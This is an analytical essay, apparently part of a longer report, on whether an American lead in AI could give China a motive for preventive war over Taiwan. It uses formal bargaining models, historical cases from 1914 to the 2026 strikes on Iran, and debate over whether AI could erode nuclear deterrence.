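A sudden acceleration comes closest to the kind of shift Powell had in mind. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research so much that one country's forces pull far ahead within a few years. Starting from even odds, with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, Krainin's condition requires the American chance of victory to reach about 0.79 if the shift takes one year, 0.83 if it takes two and 0.87 if it takes three. If the shift takes six years, even certain American victory would not meet the condition. Whether AI could shift power that far between nuclear-armed states is a separate question. The relevant date is when the new military strength exists, which could be years after the laboratory breakthrough.

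A steady productivity gap is much less threatening. Suppose, as a crude model, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined output, and that the two start out equal. The United States would need an economy nine times as large as China's to have a 0.9 chance. If American output grew 5 percent a year relative to Chinese output, an enormous gap by historical standards, reaching that size would take about 45 years. The first year would raise the US chance of winning by just over one percentage point. To reach 0.9 within three years, American output would have to more than double relative to China's every year.

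Even the 45-year shift would satisfy Krainin's condition if Beijing were extremely patient, discounting the future by less than about 0.4 percent a year. But the model treats the shift as certain, and no government can forecast relative growth over 45 years with much confidence. China could also invest more in AI or copy American methods in that time. A persistent gap would be more dangerous if AI raised military effectiveness faster than output, because the odds of winning a war could then shift well before the relative size of the two economies did.

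A lead of a few months has almost no effect by itself. If China lost 0.4 a year for six months and nothing afterwards, the loss would be about 0.01 of the total, compared with the 0.1 it would lose by fighting in the example above. But the effect of a six-month lead could vary widely, so it matters what Beijing could observe about it. If AI research is accelerating, six months might separate two very unequal generations of systems, and the leader might be able to widen the gap. China should then treat the lead as a sudden acceleration and apply the thresholds for one or two years. If Chinese developers reliably catch up six months later, and the United States cannot do anything irreversible in between, China would lose far more from a preventive war than from the American lead.

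## What past cases show about states that feared decline

### Germany in 1914

In 1914 Germany's generals expected power to shift toward Russia over about three years. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing a war to Japan in 1905, and its latest program would enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917. New railways, partly financed by French loans, would let it mobilize much faster. The German war plan relied on beating France in about six weeks, before the Russian army was ready, so faster Russian mobilization would ruin it. According to the foreign secretary's later recollection, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged him that spring to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win. Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), notes that German commanders were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia alone, but feared losing to Russia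 and France together.

After an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might step in. By early August, Germany had declared war on Russia and France. It sent most of its army against France, through neutral Belgium, although Russia was the country whose growth it feared.

Historians still dispute how deliberate this was. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted the war and that they insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so that Russia would get the blame. Copeland, whose book *The Origins of Major War* (2000) traces several great wars to fear of decline, also thinks they wanted it. Others think Germany's civilian leaders gambled on a short Balkan war and lost control. Still others hold several governments responsible. Levy and Vasquez's *The Outbreak of the First World War* (2014)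 has four chapters on the question of preventive war.

The outbreak of war in 1914 also poses a puzzle for the theory. In Powell's model, a shift in power that makes one side want to fight early gives the other side reason to wait, so Russia and France should have tried to delay the war. Yet all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favorable moment to fight. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, takes this as a sign of the limits of rationalist explanations.

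Part of the answer may be that governments badly misjudged what a war would be like. Stephen Van Evera's article on the "cult of the offensive" (1984) describes how Europeans came to expect short, decisive wars that favored the attacker, even as machine guns, barbed wire and railways made defense stronger. Such mistakes have a large effect in the models. For the three-year shift worked out earlier, the declining state's chance of victory had to fall from 50 to about 13 percent to make an attack rational. If its leaders believe war would destroy only a tenth of the stake instead of a fifth, a fall to 29 percent is enough.

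### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders faced two deadlines. In 1940 the US Congress had voted to expand the American navy by about 70 percent. Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet, then about 70 percent as strong as the American one, would be only half as strong in 1943 and less than a third as strong in 1944. The other deadline came from oil. Japan bought roughly 80 percent of its oil from the United States, which stopped selling it in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's reserves would last two years at most.

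Japan negotiated with the United States for several months. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where it had been fighting since 1937, and the Japanese army refused. On December 7 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and began conquering Southeast Asia, including the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

In a commentary published with Levy's article, Copeland describes this as a desperate preventive war that Japanese leaders chose as the lesser of two evils. Levy thinks weaker states rarely start such wars against stronger rivals that are pulling further ahead, and calls Japan an important exception. He connects Japan's decision to psychological research in which people take larger risks when all their options look like losses. The Japanese case is relevant to Beijing, which would also be the weaker side if the United States pulled further ahead in AI.

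However, Monteiro and Debs point out that by one measure Japan was a rising state. Its economy grew from 15 percent of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940. In the standard theory, a rising state should wait. They argue that Japan fought because the United States could hold back Japan's growth and could not credibly promise to stop doing so.

In their model, a weak state invests to produce something, and a strong state then bargains for part of the result. If the weak state would win a war with probability p, it can expect to keep only about a share p of any extra output, so it invests too little. If output rises with the square root of investment, for example, the two states together lose a share (1−p)² of the best possible net output, which is 64 percent if p is 0.2 and 25 percent if p is 0.5. A victor could invest freely, so war becomes rational if the two states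 together can expect to lose more from this underinvestment than from fighting.

The two accounts of Japan can be reconciled, because Japan had been rising for a decade but expected to fall behind quickly over the next three years. China could be in the same position if an American breakthrough in AI followed its long economic rise.

Scholars also disagree about how much either side reasoned this way. Some blame Japanese over-optimism, and others blame officials in Washington for making the embargo harsher than the president intended. Scholars dispute Roosevelt's motives as well. He may have been trying to deter a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union, or looking for a way into the war against Germany.

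### Comparing the oil embargo with chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. As in 1941, Washington is withholding something that its rival needs and cannot quickly replace, because it fears how the rival would use it. Bonfatti and O'Rourke, in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* (2018), model a country that is catching up with the leader but depends on imports. If the leader can blockade it, the country may attack the leader or a region rich in the resources it needs. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is arguably such a region.

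But a navy that runs out of oil has to stay in port, whereas chips keep working for years, and the PLA can fight without the newest ones. The export controls may slow China down, but they don't create a deadline for it to fight. They are also incomplete. China makes its own, less advanced AI chips, and its companies have smuggled in American chips and rented compute abroad. In 2025, Washington also loosened the rules to let Nvidia sell China some of its chips.

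Conquest also offered Japan a more direct remedy than it would offer China. Japan could repair and pump captured oil wells, but Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, parts and software that an invader could not capture along with the buildings. Japan could have ended the embargo only by giving up territory its army had fought for years to take, whereas the chip controls come with no comparable demand for territory.

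China is also much stronger than Japan was. Its economy is a little under two-thirds the size of the American economy at market exchange rates, so in Monteiro and Debs's model it should lose less from American pressure. They concluded in 2018 that economic relations would remain a force for peace between the two countries, partly because nuclear weapons make war so destructive and partly because China's membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO) makes it harder for Washington to single China out. The second reason now looks weaker, because Washington defends the chip controls as a national security matter that the WTO has no authority to judge, and the WTO has not had a working appeals body since 2019.

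### Wars that leaders considered and rejected

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and American officials knew that this would not last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, projected that the Soviets would have about 200 bombs by 1954 and could then seriously damage the United States.

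This shift fit the theory about as well as any could in size and duration, and some Americans did want to fight first. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration disowned the speech. NSC-68 had already rejected the idea, arguing that the existing American bombs were unlikely to force a surrender, that Soviet armies would probably overrun much of Europe, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. Eisenhower raised the question again in 1953, but by early 1955 official policy ruled out preventive war.

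Levy argues that a declining state is less tempted by preventive war if it can protect itself in other ways, such as finding allies or building up its own forces. The United States did both. It was still ahead in nuclear weapons and could make many more.

American leaders had a similar debate about China. President John Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate its neighbors, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint or separate action against China's nuclear program. Khrushchev was not interested. In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power, because the United States could retaliate overwhelmingly. He added that air strikes might miss some sites and that China could rebuild the rest. That September President Lyndon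 Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on October 16.

The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union and China for different reasons. It expected the Soviet bomb to cause a large shift in the balance of power, but thought a war would bring too many losses and settle too little. It had more freedom to attack China, but decided the shift it expected from a Chinese bomb did not justify a war.

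In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Chinese troops had ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island that March, and the fighting had spread to other parts of the border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if Moscow bombed the sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it did not want an attack. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, the month border talks with Moscow began.

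Historians disagree about whether the Soviets meant to attack or only to frighten China into negotiating. If the Soviets were bluffing, the threat of a preventive strike was useful to them even without a war. Near misses like this are hard to count because a government that wants concessions has good reason to look more ready to attack than it is.

### The attacks on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025, before it had nuclear weapons. On June 13, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military leadership. Nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. Both governments feared what Iran could do once it had a bomb, so Israel's attack was preventive in the terms used here, although Israel called it preemptive.

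An early US intelligence assessment estimated that the first attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, in a larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles across the region and disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

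A second attack followed within nine months, which suggests that the first had gained little time. Levy had warned in general terms that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. The same doubt applies to a denial motive over Taiwan, because an attack that delayed American AI by a year or two would leave Beijing with the same fear and a more hostile rival.

Such attacks are unusual. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, sometimes during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, find that states are more likely to attack if they expect the other country to use nuclear weapons or to behave aggressively in other ways. This supports the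 idea that Beijing's view of American intentions would matter as much as its view of American technology. They also find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter attackers. That finding is a weaker guide to Taiwan, because a state without nuclear weapons cannot retaliate on anything like the scale that the United States can.

### China's own use of force

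Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, studied China's 23 territorial disputes from 1949 to 2005. China offered concessions in 17 of them and used force in six, on a total of 16 occasions. Fravel finds that China has usually used force when its bargaining power in a dispute was falling. He measures bargaining power by how much of the contested land a state holds and how well it can project military power over the rest.

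| Dispute | What weakened China's position | What China did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan, 1954 | Washington and Taipei discussed a defence treaty, and US fighter deliveries rose | Shelled Jinmen, an island that Taiwan's Nationalist government held |
| Taiwan, 1958 | Washington planned to base nuclear missiles on Taiwan and downgraded talks with Beijing | Shelled Jinmen and Mazu |
| India, 1962 | India set up 70 new posts in border areas | Launched a large offensive, then withdrew |
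| Soviet border, 1969 | Moscow doubled its infantry divisions in the region | Ambushed border guards on Zhenbao Island |
| Paracel Islands, 1974 | Rivals occupied islands in the nearby Spratlys and began looking for oil | Took the rest of the Paracels from South Vietnam |
| Taiwan, 1995–96 | Support for independence grew, and Washington gave Taiwan's president a visa | Held exercises and missile tests that in effect blockaded two ports |

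He also describes crises that did not lead to fighting. In 1962, 1999 and 2002, Taiwan's leaders made moves that alarmed Beijing, but Washington said it did not support them, and China held back.

Fravel argues against the rival explanation that China simply exploited its strength, because it made concessions to weak neighbors such as Burma instead of attacking them. He finds that domestic politics helps to explain 1958, when Mao wanted a crisis to rally support for the Great Leap Forward, his drive for rapid industrialization. Fravel accepts that his theory does not explain China's attacks on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s, and that the evidence is too thin to show whether the theory explains China's occupation of Mischief Reef in 1994. He leaves out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because territory was not its main purpose.

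A harder problem is that almost any use of force follows some setback. In 1992, the United States agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft. Fravel counts the sale as part of the decline that led to the 1995 crisis, but China did not use force over it at the time. Weakness can also produce restraint. When South Vietnam drove Chinese fishermen out of part of the Paracels in 1959, China did nothing because it lacked the navy to respond.

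China has also changed since the period he studied. Andrew Taffer, writing in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, argues that its later behavior is reason to re-examine how it handles territorial disputes. Ketian Zhang (2019) finds that since 2007 China has mostly used non-military pressure in the South China Sea, although its forces have become much stronger. Fravel (2016) argues in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* that the basic logic still holds. China kept a low profile over these islands, which Japan controls, until Japan detained a Chinese fishing vessel in 2010 and bought three of the islands in 2012. Beijing then escalated because these actions challenged its already weak position.

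Fravel's findings only partly support the preventive argument about Taiwan. He describes a decline in China's position in a particular dispute, which can happen even while its national power grows. An American lead in AI would fit his pattern if it visibly strengthened Taiwan's defence or encouraged Taipei to move towards independence. A lead that mainly increased economic growth would fit much less well.

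Over Taiwan, China has mostly used limited force to show resolve and discourage American support. If that pattern continued, fear of American AI would be more likely to lead to missile tests or a partial blockade than to an invasion. The pattern is a weaker guide now, because China lacked the forces to invade for most of the period it covers. Limited force also did not always work. Mao ordered the shelling in 1954 partly to prevent the defence treaty, but Washington and Taipei signed it that December.

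### How often feared decline leads to war

People mostly remember the cases that ended in war, which makes fear of decline look more dangerous than it is. Britain did not fight the United States when American power overtook its own around 1900. It also did not go to war to stop Germany from rearming in the mid-1930s, partly because, Levy notes, it expected the shift in power to be temporary. Levy cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient.

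In the best-known count, the political scientist Graham Allison found that 12 of 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one ended in war. That count does not measure how often feared shifts in power led to war. Critics object to how Allison chose and coded the cases, and a list of famous rivalries is likely to leave out ones that ended peacefully. Fravel's figure of six disputes out of 23 has a clearer denominator, but it includes disputes in which China's position did not decline.

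Fuhrmann and Kreps come closer to solving the problem for nuclear programs. They explain in Good Authority that they collected both the strikes that states carried out and the known cases in which governments seriously considered a strike but decided against it. Their data still omit governments that saw a rival growing and never thought of attacking. There seems to be no reliable figure for how often a feared shift in power leads to war, though the share is probably far below Allison's three-quarters.

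Cases of restraint are also hard to learn from. In his article on the Senkakus, Fravel points out that there are usually several sufficient explanations for why a state did not use force, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. American leaders who chose not to attack the Soviet nuclear program had moral objections to doing so, too few bombs and a good alternative in containment. Beijing's restraint over Taiwan has as many possible causes, and it is hard to know which would still hold if the United States suddenly gained a lead in AI.

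## Whether AI could shift power that far between nuclear-armed states

Nuclear weapons set the Taiwan case apart from most of the wars and near misses above. An American lead in AI could make American forces far better than China's and still leave Washington unable to threaten the Chinese state, because China could retaliate with nuclear missiles. But the same lead might be more than enough to stop a fleet invading Taiwan.

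*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state project power widely and subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at one state's mercy, which is close to a decisive strategic advantage. To gain a strategic monopoly over China, the United States would have to defeat China's secure second strike, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

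### What each motive requires

A war that threatened the survival of China's government would probably go nuclear. Suppose it would destroy 95 percent of everything at stake. Even certain victory would then be worth only 0.05 to the United States, which could extract very little by threatening such a war. If the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces first, so that the war destroyed only 20 percent, victory would be worth 0.8. The American chance of victory is 1 in both cases, but d, the share of the stakes that war destroys, is no longer fixed as it was in the earlier examples.

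The denial motive depends on a shift of roughly this kind. If Beijing feared only losing the option to invade Taiwan, it would have little reason to attack the island's chip supply, because the attack would start a war over Taiwan to preserve the ability to start one later. A threat to the regime's survival could justify much larger risks. Beijing would still have to expect its own war to stay limited, because it would lose the same 95 percent in an all-out nuclear war today.

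A conventional shift in the Taiwan Strait is enough for the seizure motive, such as the rise from 0.5 to about 0.83 within two years in the earlier example. The motive doesn't depend on any change in China's nuclear forces, and it is stronger if they stay as they are, because Beijing would count on them to deter the United States from retaking the island.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, explain why a nuclear arsenal may not protect interests further from home. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country that loses the race to AGI could still defend its own territory but would lose conventional conflicts elsewhere.

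Taiwan fits this pattern only loosely, since Beijing cares about the island far more than Americans care about Ukraine. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. China could accept a high risk if it were losing in the strait. But a threat to use nuclear weapons over a failed landing is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack, and it would not get troops across the water.

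### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that AI would make the leading country dominant even over nuclear rivals. In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that automated research would bring economic growth and new weapons, which would let that country disarm an opponent.

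The chain starts with AI taking over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They mean research done entirely by AI, which goes well beyond helping human researchers. Still, AI has helped with AI engineering and produced new results in mathematics and physics, so this link has more evidence behind it than the later ones.

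Aschenbrenner then expects AI to solve robotics and automate physical work, and thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. Suppose the American economy outgrew China's by 30 percent a year. In the crude model used earlier, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of combined output, the American chance would rise by about 0.065 in the first year, close to the largest shift that Powell found between great powers. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would take more than eight years, which is too slow for Krainin's condition unless δ is about 0.98 or higher. Growth alone would probably not be enough, so the argument depends mostly on weapons.

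Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if AI compressed a century of military progress into less than ten years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. That may be right about conventional battles, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

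He imagines the leading state countering a nuclear rival with sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI research accelerated sufficiently. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow these developments.

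Most of these weapons do not exist. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more concrete argument, that AI could make missile defence affordable. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, the leading country might build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

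His own figures imply a smaller saving. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration make up between half and 70 percent of spending. Even if AI made all of that free, rockets would still cost 31 to 51 percent as much as they do now. A tenfold fall requires production to become much cheaper too. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, noting that research and testing also raise the price of components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

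### Fearon's reply

Fearon looks for a countermeasure to each of these scenarios. If AI could hack into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks (air-gapping). Some orders would still have to travel by radio, but he thinks encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect them. If AI could predict a general's decisions, the general could decide by tossing a coin in private. However intelligent the AI was, it would lack the information to predict the result.

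Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. A country could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities in advance or release underwater drones near ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put them in Qinghai Lake, far inland.

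Fearon's most general objection is that nobody could test a disarming strike. It would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at nearly the same moment, in thousands of steps that the attacker could not rehearse against the real target. Suppose China had 100 hidden launchers with one missile each, and the United States could destroy each launcher independently with probability 0.99. The chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A missile defence that stopped nine in ten of the surviving missiles would raise the chance of escaping retaliation to about 90 percent. But the United States could only estimate these probabilities, and one shared error, such as a decoy that no sensor could distinguish from a launcher, could save many launchers at once.

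He also doubts that good ideas would quickly become military power. When AI solves a well-defined problem in biology, the answer can lead almost directly to a new drug. A new weapon, by contrast, needs factories and production processes. People with different information and conflicting interests must then make thousands of decisions about how to use it, and more intelligence does not resolve those conflicts.

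Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, also expect deterrence to survive in most circumstances. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, they stress that some countermeasures are cheap. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker. The defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's for any of these.

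They also doubt that economic superiority would overcome nuclear deterrence. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have had little success in forcing it to give way on issues it cares about. If an AI system appeared to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, a president might not trust the result, or might refuse to launch hundreds of warheads based on it.

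Some countermeasures could preserve deterrence but raise the risk of accidental nuclear war. Fast-moving launchers have more accidents, and a government that feared losing contact with its forces might let junior officers decide when to fire.

### The limits of a superintelligence

Fearon offers no defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He calls arguments that assume such abilities "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI is assumed to have any ability that physics allows, no defence is good enough. Racing to build it also makes little sense on that assumption, because nobody could trust their own government with it.

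RAND researcher Edward Geist looks for firmer limits in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). To find every launcher, a computer has to combine noisy readings from many sensors into one picture of what is where, a task called sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist argues that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike is computationally intractable, meaning that no possible computer could finish it in a useful time. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book, adds that Geist expects moving targets in a cluttered environment to keep escaping detection even as sensors improve.

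Geist also thinks AI could help the side that is hiding, by acting as a "fog of war machine" that produces convincing deceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues include the same machine in their list of possible superweapons. Either side could use it, though it seems more useful to the defender, who only has to create doubt.

Winter-Levy is not sure he fully agrees with Geist about intractability. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and computers often find approximate solutions that are good enough. An approximate solution is less useful here than in most fields, since one missed submarine could destroy several cities.

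A simpler answer to both Fearon and Geist is that people cannot list what a much more intelligent system would think of. Fearon's countermeasures work against methods that humans have already imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some superweapons to be "unknown unknowns", and Aschenbrenner says new science might, for example, make it possible to switch off all nuclear weapons from a distance. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence.

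This answer is hard to refute, but it supports less than Aschenbrenner claims. Not knowing the limits is a reason to give a disarming capability some probability, but not a reason to think one likely, and even less a reason to expect it during a two-year lead. Even a very intelligent attacker would still face the problem of testing, unless it found a way to get information about weapons the defender was hiding.

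Winter-Levy and Lalwani put less weight on AI's ultimate limits than on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, they think there could be a period of real vulnerability, though they expect slow institutions to hold back the leading state too. The United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, but it still could not have carried out a disarming strike.

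A partial ability to disarm China might still matter. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would be devastating, but American policy has long treated the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. If Beijing believed that Washington saw that difference, such an ability would make American threats more credible in a crisis over Taiwan.

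### From a better model to a stronger force

Stopping an invasion is much easier than disarming China. Invasion ships are large, they have to cross at least 130 kilometres of water, and the defender does not have to sink all of them. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used missiles and sea drones to push Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones and hold up an invasion for a month while other forces got ready.

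AI could speed up the design of new weapons and some of the testing, but it would do much less to speed up budgets and basing agreements. Even if an American AI model took only a few weeks to design a cheap drone that could find and hit ships despite heavy jamming, engineers would still have to build prototypes and try them at sea, where waves and salt water expose faults that simulations miss. The manufacturer would need a factory and a supply of motors, batteries and explosives. Congress would have to pay for thousands of drones, and the armed forces would have to train crews and store the drones near Taiwan before a war began, which might require the consent of Japan or the Philippines.

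The Pentagon's Replicator program gives an idea of the delay. It began in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Countries at war can move faster. Ukraine and Russia have sometimes changed their drones within weeks, but they already had the factories and trained crews.

Drones also need constant replacement. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jammers and netting, and that any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other's main target. The speed of resupply would therefore limit what even a very capable AI could do on the battlefield. That is a problem for the United States, because China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and would be fighting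 next to its own coast.

AI could even move the odds towards China. Fearon notes that better targeting could help the PLA disable American forces in the Western Pacific, which Chinese missiles already threaten, at the start of an attack. He guesses that AI would favour the defender overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. Ships crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed. If he is right, Taiwan's position could improve even if Chinese AI were as good as American AI, and slowing American AI would then not preserve Beijing's option to invade.

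Cyber operations could shift power sooner than new hardware, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic's Mythos model can find vulnerabilities in software, and Pimpale thinks this ability could be used to delay or confuse a country's early warning of nuclear attack, though he doubts that AI could take over such a system outright. Even cutting a country's links to its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed.

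An invasion is more exposed to hacking than a nuclear arsenal. It depends on many ships, aircraft and landing units following one plan, and Fearon expects cyberattacks to reduce any commander's confidence in a complex operation. Cyberattacks have had modest results, though. Weisiger observes that none has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. The evidence so far from drones and hacking therefore gives Beijing some reason to worry about whether a landing on Taiwan would succeed, but much less reason to worry about its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

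The United States would have to build far more to threaten that second strike. Pimpale describes radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes, laser satellites that can see up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow each submarine once they find it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028. Winter-Levy mentions that a missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles, but could not stop Russia's, could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

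Mobile launchers may be more vulnerable in the short run. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, so better AI could find more launchers without new hardware. In a longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale adds that in peacetime most nuclear weapons sit at known bases and only a few submarines are hidden at sea. China could respond by keeping more of its forces on the move.

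In the models, a delay before the shift begins only postpones China's reason to attack, while a slower shift can remove it. Suppose nothing changes for five years, and then a new force enters service within a single year and raises the American chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. With the other numbers as before, China should not attack now, because it could have several more years of peace and attack shortly before the new force was ready, at the same odds as today. If the same rise were spread evenly over the six years, it would be too slow to meet Krainin's condition at any point. Steady drone production would be more like the slow shift, while new software for existing sensors could cause a sudden one.

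## Attacking on uncertain evidence

In Powell's and Krainin's models, the declining state knows how far power will shift and when. Beijing would have to guess at both, because American companies and agencies can keep much of their AI work secret, and even they do not know what it will let an army do in five years.

### Hidden investment

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength, for example by building a nuclear weapon. In their model, one state chooses whether to make an investment that will strengthen it later. Its rival sees only an imperfect signal of that choice, then either attacks or makes an offer.

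Suppose first that a rival can see everything a state does to become stronger, and that the resulting shift in power would be large enough to justify an attack. If the state invested, it would pay the cost and then be attacked before it gained the new strength. This credible threat deters the state from investing, so the rival has no reason to attack and peace holds.

Now suppose the state can hide the investment. Let s be the chance that the rival detects it, k its cost, and E its military effect, meaning what the new strength would be worth to the investing state, discounted because it arrives later. The state pays k in any case but gains E only if the rival misses the investment, which happens with probability 1−s. It will hold back if

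(1−s)·E ≤ k.

If E = 0.4 and k = 0.1, then 1−s can be at most 0.25, so peace requires the rival to detect the investment at least 75 percent of the time. The damage from an attack does not appear in the condition because the rival makes the offers in this model. It offers the other state only what that state could expect from fighting, so the state expects to do no worse in a war than by accepting the offer.

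If s is only 0.5, investing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and costs 0.1. A rival that attacked only when it had evidence would be inviting the state to invest. But if the rival always attacked, the state would never invest and the attacks would be pointless. So the state invests some of the time, and the rival sometimes attacks without having detected anything. To remove the profit from investing, the rival has to attack with probability

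1 − k/[(1−s)·E]

when it sees no signal, which is half the time with these numbers.

Some of those attacks hit a state that wasn't investing. Suppose attacking lowers the rival's payoff by 0.2 but prevents a loss of 0.4 if the state is investing. The rival is then willing to attack without a signal if it sees at least a 50 percent chance of a hidden investment, and the state's best strategy is to invest two-thirds of the time. War breaks out in two-thirds of cases, and a quarter of those wars are against a state that wasn't investing.

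If the attacker's losses from war are only 0.1, a 25 percent chance that the other state has invested is enough to justify attacking. The other state responds by investing less often, 40 percent of the time, but half of the wars are now mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also find that, in general, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to wage it against a rival that is not arming.

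### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro's example of a mistaken preventive war is the American invasion of Iraq. United Nations weapons inspectors had left the country in 1998. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could have a bomb within the decade, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof, because the proof might be a nuclear explosion. The invasion began in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

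The case fits the model in several ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders saw an Iraqi bomb as much more dangerous, which corresponds to a higher E. They also expected a short, cheap war. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and could not prove it, and its leader, Saddam Hussein, had some reason to keep Iran unsure what he had left. The failure to find weapons was therefore weak evidence that Iraq had none.

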